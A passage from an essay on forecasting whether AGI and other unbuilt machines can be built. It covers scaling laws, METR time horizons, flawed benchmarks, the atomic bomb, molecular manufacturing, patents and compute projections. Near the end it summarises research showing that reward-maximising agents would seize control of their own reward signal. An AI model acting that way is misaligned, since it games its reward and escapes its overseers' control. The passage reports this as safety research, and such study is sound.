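where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation one added, since nobody can predict text perfectly. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it closely matched the final loss. The test material was the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

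This answers the first-step objection well, but only for loss. OpenAI knew how its method would behave at 10,000 times the scale of its experiments, much as the Wrights knew how a large wing would behave. However, the Wrights had predicted the property they needed, whereas OpenAI had predicted loss, which is not what people buy a language model for.

### Why low loss isn't ability

One difficulty is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on a hard mathematical insight. The old model gives those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a better model predicts them with near certainty. The average loss falls by ln(1,000)/1,000,000, or about 0.000007. That change would be too small to see on a graph of loss, although the new model could do mathematics that the old one couldn't.

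Smooth progress can also produce sudden jumps in ability. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise.

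Developers can sometimes predict abilities directly. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

Another test in the same report shows a trend reversing. Models had to say whether someone was right to accept a bet given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its result. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted failure.

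*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed using it to pace AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it has the same limitations as the loss. It can show how fast pretraining is improving, but finding out what the resulting systems can do requires testing them.

### METR's time horizons

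Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a problem specific to tests of ability. Models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, so researchers write a harder one. Nobody can compare the scores on the two, so there is no long-term trend to extrapolate.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found a way to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting the curve

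p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty and not how long a model can work alone, though people often misread it that way. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

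In January 2026, METR (2026) published horizons of about 4 minutes for early versions of GPT-4, 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time depends on the starting year. It was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 12 hours takes

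log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings.

At 89 days each, that is 338 days. The middle column of the table gives the resulting dates, counted from the release of Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | A month-long task at 50% success | A month-long task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

The last column shows how much the dates depend on the required success rate. Opus 4.6 could do tasks of only about 70 minutes with 80% reliability, so reaching the target length takes 7.2 doublings. The dates assume that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, which METR has found to be roughly true. Few employers would be satisfied with 80% reliability, let alone 50%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

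A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict the result much better than chance.

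### How firm the starting point is

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the projected date for the month-long task is November 2027 if the starting point is 5.3 hours and July 2026 if it is 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had recently sped up or the jump was a statistical artifact.

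The uncertainty is so large because METR had few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured people's times for just five of those and estimated the rest. No task took more than 30 hours, so a month-long task would be more than five times as long as any in the collection. METR also had few mid-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the progress of 2025 was on tasks lasting one to four hours, and METR's original collection had only 14 of those.

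In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. Correcting the largest errors cuts a horizon by 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate. The three doubling times date from before the correction, which would lengthen them only slightly.

Other choices change the estimates more. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. All of the difference came from a few public tasks, mostly in machine learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The longest human times are also probably too high, because a task is more likely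 to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Going from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling, so nearly all of the extrapolation to a month covers task lengths that METR could not reliably measure when it published the 12-hour estimate.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may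 have made progress in those years look faster than it was. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well and horizons kept doubling quickly.

These errors are too small to explain the whole trend. They could multiply or divide a horizon by two or three, while the measured horizons grew almost a hundredfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a January 2026 post (METR, 2026), a co-author defended the original study's core results but said that many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

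### The readings of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

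These figures allow a rough test of the extrapolation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, 210 days after Opus 4.6 came out. If the horizon started at 12 hours, it would have grown to about 62 hours by then with a doubling time of 89 days, 36 hours with 131 days, and 25 hours with 196 days. Astra's horizon of "about a week" is about 40 working hours, so the middle forecast came closest. The agreement may be partly luck, because the tasks have changed and "about a week" is a loose figure. If the horizon doubles every 110 days from 40 hours, it will reach a month in April 2027.

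In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and the November figure is close to the top of her range. Her forecast was too low because she had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate only slightly to allow for the recent acceleration.

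*METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would probably slow in that year or the next. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A share that has grown from 1% to 50% can't grow fiftyfold again. An observer of clock speeds needed the same kind of reasoning, based on a specific input and an estimate of when its growth must slow. As of November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures.

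Progress could also accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

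### Faulty tests

A trend in test scores is only as reliable as the tests. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith criticize the use of such trends to argue for AGI, starting with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers used for years to advertise new models. The top scores reached about 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

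Landgrebe and Smith treat both findings as reasons to discount the scores, but memorised answers make a model look more able than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less able. The set has 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the total. If none of these can be passed without a memorised answer, a model that has memorised nothing can score at most 84%. Scores near 80% are therefore weak evidence of which of the best models is better, or of how much further they could improve.

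Landgrebe and Smith contrast the 23% that leading models scored on SWE-bench Pro in 2025 with scores of over 70% for similar models on the older test. They admit that some of the gap is because the new problems are longer and harder. But their essay is dated October 2026, and the 23% was long out of date by then. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% before the test, like the older one, turned out to be faulty. Although those faults make the 80.3% unreliable as a measure of ability, the 23% can no longer be used as evidence of what models can't do.

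Landgrebe and Smith's general diagnosis is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. This is a danger for every famous test, including METR's, where OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting to outdo each other's time horizons, according to The Indian Express. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which helps. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible.

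ARC-AGI-3 is one of two newer tests designed to resist memorisation. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model remembers. OpenAI had designed some features of that harness. Of Astra's two scores, only the 62.7% comes from the standard harness and is comparable across companies, so a trend line from 0.5% to 99.9% would partly measure the change of harness.

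Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, the research group Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model had really solved all of those, its true score would have been only about 47%, so most of the improvement must have come from better systems.

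These rises show that a low score on a new test is weak evidence about the future. In March 2026 someone could have cited 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that language models don't cope with unfamiliar situations, but about four months later scores had risen too far to support that claim. But both lines must stop at 100%, so neither can be extended to a more distant target such as AGI.

### Tidy tasks and real work

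The remaining doubt about METR's trend is whether AGI lies on the same scale. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, considers the time a task takes people a flawed measure of its difficulty. His objection is understandable, since multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes a person hours and a computer a fraction of a second, while people can recognise a sarcastic remark in a second. Fithian's analysis shows that human time predicts which of METR's software tasks are hard for AI, apart from the flat stretch, but it can't show the same for other kinds of tasks.

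METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a program scores the results, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting harm. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

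There are now measurements of AI progress on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's had on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

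However, these figures imply a 50% horizon of only two or three hours, compared with about forty on METR's tasks. The gap is around four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate. Part of it arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than OpenAI's researchers would on familiar work. The rest suggests that real tasks are harder for AI than tidy ones of the same length. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

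Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that the popular graphs badly overstate what AI can do. He finds that the horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the dates in the last column of the table are too early for real research. However, his comparison covers only four months at one company, which is a short period for extrapolating a gap.

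The graph may not cover work that calls for judgement. Reinforcement learning has quickly improved models at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

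A result of zero gives no doubling time to extrapolate from, so it can't show whether useful designs are one year away or twenty. After ARC-AGI-3, it would also be rash to treat zero as a lasting barrier. But the result does mean that anyone who expects AI to do this work soon needs evidence other than METR's trend line, which so far is based on tasks that a computer can score.

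## How other unbuilt machines were judged

METR could extrapolate from dozens of existing AI systems. When two physicists told the British government in 1940 that a uranium bomb was possible, nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so the government had no such trend to go on. British scientists studied the idea for little more than a year before concluding, correctly, that the bomb would work. After decades of argument, people still disagree about some other unbuilt machines, including factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule.

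### A bomb on paper

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made their case in the few pages of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*.

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split. This fission releases energy and, by the memorandum's figures, an average of about 2.3 neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Other physicists had given good reasons to think a chain reaction could never make a bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water helps them split the rare uranium-235, but then about a ten-thousandth of a second passes between one fission and the next. The uranium would heat up, expand and let the neutrons escape before it had released much more energy than ordinary explosives do.

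Frisch and Peierls accepted these arguments but noticed that they applied only to natural uranium and slow neutrons. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the reaction, and each would split another nucleus within a few billionths of a second.

Peierls already had a theory of how large the lump of uranium must be. He had published it in the autumn of 1939 without putting in any numbers because, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains, physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Now he and Frisch put them in. The average distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus is

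λ = 1 / (n × σ),

where n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. They calculated that the critical radius, at which fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface, is 0.8 × λ. Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they assumed 10 barns. (A barn is 10^−24 square centimetres.) That made λ 2.6 centimetres and the critical radius 2.1 centimetres, which corresponds to a mass of 600 grams.

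The true figure is 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate, according to Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Their main mistake was the cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement of all the ways a neutron can interact with natural uranium, of which fission is only one. The critical mass depends on the cube of λ, so putting 1.2 barns into their formula gives about 340 kilograms. That is too high because the formula makes other simplifications, such as ignoring the neutrons that bounce off nuclei and so stay in the sphere for longer.

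*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still calls Frisch and Peierls's analysis "fundamentally sound". Their main conclusion, that an aeroplane could carry such a bomb, held even though the bomb needed 46 kilograms of uranium instead of 600 grams. The error mattered more for the budget. They imagined a plant with 100,000 separating tubes that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, so making enough for one bomb would take 460 days instead of six. The tubes were also a mistake. Frisch found that the method did not work on the uranium gas they had proposed, and engineers had to separate the uranium in other ways.

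In Germany, the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave figures for the critical mass that ranged from ten kilograms to several tons at different times, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016). When he heard in August 1945 that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, he didn't believe it at first because he couldn't imagine how they had obtained two tons of uranium-235. The plant in the memorandum would have needed 55 years to make that much. Whether the bomb looked feasible depended on the critical mass, which people could calculate and then check.

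### Replacing guesses with measurements

*The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that the memorandum led the British government to set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, in mid-1940. One member, James Chadwick, saw that the memorandum's fission cross-section of 10 barns was far too high. An American measurement on natural uranium implied only about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. Chadwick suspected that this was too low, because the nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns, but Niels Bohr had argued that the fission cross-section for fast neutrons should not exceed that area. In the memorandum's formula, 1.7 barns gives a critical mass of about 120 kilograms and 0.4 barns gives more than nine tonnes. Chadwick therefore started a programme with Frisch at Liverpool to measure the cross-section.

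In 1941 the committee reported that the bomb was "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion if pure uranium-235 could be made available, though nobody had yet separated more than a trace of it. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the true value. It considered the explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

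Enrico Fermi's team tested part of the theory in Chicago in December 1942, with a pile of natural uranium and graphite that sustained a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls had thought it "fairly certain" that a mixture of natural uranium and water could not do this. They were right about water, but the pile worked because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons. It could not explode, but it confirmed that chain reactions work and suggested a way to make plutonium, another possible bomb material.

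At Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, physicists reassembled four accelerators from universities and measured the cross-sections again. Mark Chadwick says the uncertainties in the nuclear data, which had often exceeded 25–50%, were often below 5–10% by 1945. In the memorandum's formula, a cross-section 25% lower than expected more than doubles the critical mass, while one 5% lower adds only 17%. Larger spheres of enriched uranium did not arrive until April 1945, so the designers had to rely on these measurements for most of their work.

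The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing tens of thousands of people. The scientists who built it had never tested a complete one. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The scientists had test-fired the gun with ordinary uranium, and Frisch had dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly, which started an explosive chain reaction for a fraction of a second. They skipped a full test because they were confident that the bomb would work and a test would have used up nearly all their enriched uranium.

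The designers were less sure of the plutonium bomb. Plutonium from reactors turned out to emit so many stray neutrons that a gun would be too slow, and the bomb would blow itself apart before releasing most of its energy. They had to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeezed it evenly from all sides, which nobody had done before. They tested that design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity explosion. Both bombs relied on the same nuclear theory, but the designers fully tested only the one with the unfamiliar mechanism.

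### Factories that place molecules

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. The writing would have to be 25,000 times smaller in each direction. At that size, a fine dot in a printed picture would still be about 32 atoms across, which is more than enough atoms to form it. In 1985 Tom Newman, a student at Stanford, used an electron beam to write a page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at the scale Feynman had specified.

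In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) use Feynman's argument to introduce exploratory engineering, the engineer Eric Drexler's term for working out what future tools could build before those tools exist. Drexler studied molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them together to make large products.

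In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler used only well-established physics and left wide margins wherever he was unsure of a quantity. He also claimed only a lower bound on what is possible. For example, he designed a computer out of sliding rods a few atoms thick. He expected electronic computers of that size to be faster, but he could calculate how the rods would behave. If the rods would work, future engineers could build a computer at least as good.

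The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said in 2001 that such machines could not work. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide every atom near the reaction site, so it would need many "fingers". Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) wide. They would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

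Drexler answered that his machines would have no such fingers. They would bring whole molecules together in the right position and let them react, much as ribosomes in living cells do when they assemble proteins. When the two debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

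Smalley's argument doesn't prove impossibility. By 2003 experimenters had used the tip of a microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, so fingers don't always get in the way. But his question was a good one, because joining one molecule to one atom is far less than the millions of different operations a factory would have to perform with hardly any errors.

Congress asked the US National Research Council to look into molecular manufacturing. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council accepted that people could calculate how such systems might perform. But it found that the speeds, error rates and energy efficiency they could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best line of research could not be reliably predicted either. The council did not say that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and it recommended funding researchers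 who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models.

That seems right. Wide margins protect a design against errors in quantities that its author knows are uncertain, but not against an unforeseen reaction that ruins the product. The bomb's designers discovered an unforeseen problem with reactor plutonium by experiment, in time to change the design. Drexler had no complete machines to test, and twenty years after the council's report nobody has built a molecular factory.

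### Exploratory engineering without a design

Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed something similar for AI, though they admit this stretches Drexler's definition. They wanted to use the mathematical structure of future AI systems to predict how those systems might behave. They started from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable optimal agent, but considered only versions that a computer could run in principle.

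Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some agents of this kind would seize control of their own inputs. An agent that tries to maximize a reward signal can do very well by feeding itself the signal, just as rats in an experiment kept pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains. In 2012 Hibbard described conditions under which an agent would not do this. It would need some advance knowledge of its environment, and a goal defined by its own model of the world instead of by a reward signal.

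Results like these could warn developers before anyone builds a dangerous system, but they show only how an agent with this structure would behave if someone built it. Drexler tried to show that a particular machine would work, whereas Muehlhauser and Hibbard deliberately leave open whether AIXI is a useful route to human-level AI. They mention that an approximation of AIXI had learned to play Pac-Man, and that some experts doubted it would lead much further. Their method therefore gives no lower bound on what people can build. To get one, a researcher would need a design that somebody could afford to run and a calculation of how well it would perform.

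### What an inventor has to disclose

Patent examiners routinely judge unbuilt machines. In the United States, an inventor can patent a device she has never made if her description would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use it without too much experimentation. Courts consider factors such as how much guidance the description gives, how predictable the field is and how much the inventor claims.

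The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, four years before anyone discovered fission. He understood that neutrons could multiply and that the material would have to exceed a critical size. But he didn't know which element to use, and he had high hopes for beryllium, which doesn't work. A skilled physicist therefore could not have built a reactor from his description.

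Inventors also have to disclose more if they claim more. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a certain protein, and it claimed every antibody that worked the same way. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected these claims because Amgen had left other scientists to find the remaining antibodies by trial and error. "An AI system that can do any job a person can" also describes a thing by what it does. Someone who says we already know how to build one should be able to explain how in enough detail that a skilled engineer could do it without first completing a research project.

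The US patent office usually accepts a written description without a working model, but it may demand a model of a perpetual-motion machine because well-tested laws of physics imply that the machine will fail. In the 1980s Joseph Newman sought a patent on a device that he said produced more energy than it consumed. Government scientists tested it and measured less energy coming out than going in, and the courts upheld the patent office's refusal.

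Enablement is a useful standard, but a patent is weak evidence that a machine works. Examiners usually judge the description without building anything, and in 2005 they granted a patent on a spacecraft that was supposed to fly by altering the vacuum of space. They also don't consider whether anyone could afford the machine.

### How far along a technology is

Since the 1970s, NASA has graded technologies by how thoroughly people have tested them. Its technology readiness levels run from 1 to 9. At level 1 researchers have observed only the basic principles. By level 4 they have made the main components work together in a laboratory, by level 6 they have tested a prototype in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has done its job on a real mission.

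Mark Chadwick applies readiness levels to the atomic bomb in hindsight. The gun-type uranium bomb had a high readiness level because its physics was becoming well established, and the main difficulty was producing enough uranium-235. The plutonium bomb was much less ready because, as late as 1943, people could only guess at many of plutonium's properties.

For AI, a readiness level means little without a statement of how general the system must be. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) therefore plots readiness against generality for several AI technologies. A program that recognises a few spoken commands can be at level 9 while one that follows any conversation in a noisy room is still a prototype. If readiness falls steeply as generality rises, success with the narrow version is little evidence about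 the broad one. The paper's ratings predate ChatGPT and are out of date, but the chart still helps prevent people from using a narrow success to support a general claim.

A readiness level records what people have already tested and doesn't predict whether they will reach the next level. A technology can stay at level 3 for decades because a component that worked alone fails when combined with others. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can be finished has to examine the remaining problems one by one.

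### Checking the plans for a quantum computer

The US military research agency DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to judge whether anyone can build a quantum computer that is worth its cost for industry by 2033. Quantum computers store information in qubits, fragile physical systems that can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Small ones exist, but nobody has yet built one that meets this standard. DARPA set the required performance in advance by specifying that the value of the machine's computations must exceed what the machine costs.

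Companies pass through three stages. In Stage A, a company describes a machine and a plausible way to build it, and can receive up to $1 million. Stage B pays up to $15 million for a detailed research plan, including the main risks, how the company will reduce them and which prototypes it needs. In Stage C, which pays up to $300 million, government experts judge, before the full machine exists, whether the company can build it as designed and whether it would work as intended. DARPA (2024) told applicants that Stage C should end when both sides agree the company has reduced the major risks enough to finalize its design and start manufacturing.

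DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organizations. On 7 October 2026 it moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, alongside Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Seven other companies were in Stage B and two in Stage A. The agency now thinks at least one company will more likely than not build a useful quantum computer by 2033. The programme's director, Micah Stoutimore, said "we increasingly expect" somebody to succeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*.

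DARPA's reason for this estimate is that the companies face different obstacles. They make their qubits from trapped ions, neutral atoms, silicon, superconducting circuits or light, so a problem that stops one of them need not stop the others. Suppose each of the six companies in Stage C had only a 15% chance of success. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

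1 − 0.85^6 = 62%.

If a single obstacle could stop them all, the figure could be as low as 15%. The number of companies trying to build AGI may likewise be weak evidence that one will succeed. Most of the leading ones train similar networks on similar data, so a limit on what that method can do would affect them all.

Outsiders have to take much of DARPA's judgement on trust, because they can see which companies advance but not the full technical assessments. The method is still better than asking the companies, because experts examine a specific design against a fixed target and a date, and the companies get money in steps as the risks fall.

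People judging whether a large quantum computer can be built have an advantage that people judging AI lack, because they already know some of what the machine could do. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer with few enough errors could quickly factor very large numbers, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. The uncertainty is about whether anyone can build one. People are more confident that the next generation of AI systems can be built than about what those systems will be able to do.

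### Whether a much larger training run is possible

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked whether the computation used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, training the largest models in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably needed. The paper identified possible limits on this growth and estimated the largest training run that each would allow.

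| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

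Latency is the least familiar of these limits. A network learns in a long series of updates, and each takes a minimum time because signals have to pass through every layer and between chips. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps less and less. They can fit only so much useful training into a few months, however many chips they buy.

The power estimate shows how the calculation works. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips. Each needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, which comes to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

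27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5,600 megawatts,

or about 6 gigawatts. That is only about half a percent of America's generating capacity, but it is more than any single factory uses. Epoch AI later estimated the capacity of all the AI data centres in the United States at 5 gigawatts, so this one run would need more power than all of them together.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and that power was the most likely obstacle. Even if every limit fell at the low end of the group's range, a company that linked several sites could still train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's computation. Much larger runs would therefore be possible even if the main estimate were ten times too high, just as the conclusion that the bomb could be built held despite a larger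 error.

Two years later, the supply of chips is growing fast, but by less than fourfold a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continues, the figure will be about 240 times higher in 2030 than in 2024. Fourfold annual growth in training would require an increase of about 4,100 times, which is 17 times more. Longer training runs and simpler arithmetic could cover a factor of six of that gap. Developers would have to find the remaining factor of three elsewhere, perhaps by devoting a larger share of their chips to one run.

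The number of chips looks manageable. By the study's figures, 100 million H100s would be enough for 9 × 10^29 operations, so 2 × 10^29 would take about 22 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. Even if its shipments never rose above that rate, they would add up to 22 million by the middle of 2029. Those chips will not all go into one training run, and every chip needs electricity.

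Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up study, still judged that growth could continue to 2030. It listed nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. These would be reasons to doubt that anyone will carry out the training run, but some are unrelated to whether it is technically possible.

Even a completed run might produce a disappointing model. Epoch AI suggested that the advance might be as drastic as the one from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4, because computation would increase by about as much. This is only an analogy, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its abilities. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, points out that developers will run out of natural text at around the same time, and suggests that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already had. If so,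 the models of 2030 could disappoint. According to the post, computation will probably grow only a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029, so an advance that would have taken another six years at the old pace could take more than twenty.

Frisch and Peierls had a formula for how much uranium would explode, and when their answer was wrong, other physicists could find the incorrect input and measure it. Nobody has a tested formula for how much training would produce AGI. Epoch AI has good reasons to think that companies could pay for 2 × 10^29 operations of training, but nobody knows whether that is a hundred times more than AGI needs or a hundred times too little, or whether any amount of this kind of training would be enough.

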